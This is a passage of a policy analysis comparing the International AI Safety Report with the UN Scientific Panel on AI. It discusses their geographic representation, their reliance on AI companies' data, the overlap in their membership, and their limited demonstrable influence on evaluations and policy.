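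The Dialogue changed the first of these facts, at least for two days. The UN has 193 member states, so if 163 sent delegations, at most 30 were absent and at least 88 of the 118 attended. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are narrowing.

The Panel's membership is also much broader than the Safety Report's. Its members come from 37 countries, eight of them African, while the United States and China have two members each. Three African countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report, and at least four African organisations reviewed it. But nearly all the report's writers work in North America or Europe, and none lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or India.

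The Panel acknowledges that most studies of AI's effects concern rich, English-speaking countries. Because it can only summarise research, it will reproduce that bias whoever its members are, but they can draw attention to the little evidence there is from other places. The preliminary report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticide". It also points out that safeguards against fraud may not fit East Africa, where a scam might use mobile money and a local language.

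Poorer countries would need money to produce more such evidence. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. The Panel suggests creating national and regional safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators, and mentions the UN secretary-general's proposal for a Global Fund on AI. Some participants wanted to do more than fund the usual kinds of studies. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting held just after the Dialogue, where researchers and campaigners, many from the global South, discussed the results with the co-chairs. The moderator called for rethinking what counts as evidence, according to the Global Network Initiative's final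 report. That could help bring in what nurses or farmers know from experience, though reviewers would still need some way to check it.

### Dependence on companies' data

Both projects rely on research that others have chosen to publish, and developers hold much of the most important evidence. The Safety Report's account of criminals and state-backed groups using AI in cyberattacks rests largely on analyses by AI companies. The Safety Report also notes that developers have incentives to keep information to themselves. The Panel warns that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers decide to share.

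A company's statement can also gain authority as others repeat it. The Panel reports that AI developers are using AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive about Google. The figure may be accurate for Google, but readers of a UN report could easily mistake it for an independent finding about the whole industry.

The usual reply is that a synthesis can expose such gaps even if it cannot fill them, and both reports do so. The Panel calls for independent assessment like that of medicines and aircraft, and says that without it, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. But the Panel has no right to demand documents from companies. Embedded evaluators and the EU's AI Office are better placed to get unpublished data. If they publish what they learn, the two projects can use it, although redactions like those in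 METR's October assessment of Anthropic would limit how much they could use.

### Two projects with similar work

Both reports cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and jobs, and both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two senior advisers to the Safety Report, also sit on the Panel.

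Some duplication is useful, because two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are more convincing than one. But these groups are not fully separate, because Bengio leads both. He also campaigns on the subject, and urged the Security Council to act immediately. The Safety Report still presents sceptics' views fairly, and its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. But a government that distrusts him has no comparable international assessment led by someone else.

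The better argument for having two bodies is that they do different jobs. The Safety Report can study a few risks in depth with a team of specialists. The UN Panel covers more harms, including the harms to privacy and children that worry many Americans in the polls in section 3. It also has a mandate from nearly every government that voted.

The American government, which has the most direct authority over most frontier developers, declined to back the Safety Report and voted against the Panel. Both still have access to American expertise, since two Americans sit on the Panel and several American companies reviewed the Report. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the AI summits of summer 2026. Such a divide makes it harder for either country to rely on the other's assessment of a risk.

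### Effects on evaluations and policy

Neither body can order a company to run a test or a government to change a law, and it is hard to find a case where either body clearly caused such a change. The EU's code of practice is the most plausible candidate. The four risks that every signatory must assess (section 5) all feature in the Safety Report, and Bengio helped to write the code's safety chapter. But the code's first draft listed these risks in November 2024, two months before the first full edition of the report. The two documents may overlap only because the same small group of experts contributed to both.

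The Panel's effect on the Dialogue is equally uncertain. Delegates heard its findings before discussions began, and the co-chairs' summary echoes some of them, such as the need to bridge gaps between countries. But the organisers had chosen that subject as a theme before the Panel reported.

Politicians have drawn their own conclusions from the science. At the launch of the Panel's report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Panel could not have said this without prescribing policy.

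According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Companies and governments could make any influence the Panel has on them easier to see by replying to its findings in writing before then. For example, the Panel has noted that developers define their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside verification. In reply, each developer could state who, if anyone, verifies its thresholds, and each government could state whether it intends to require verification.
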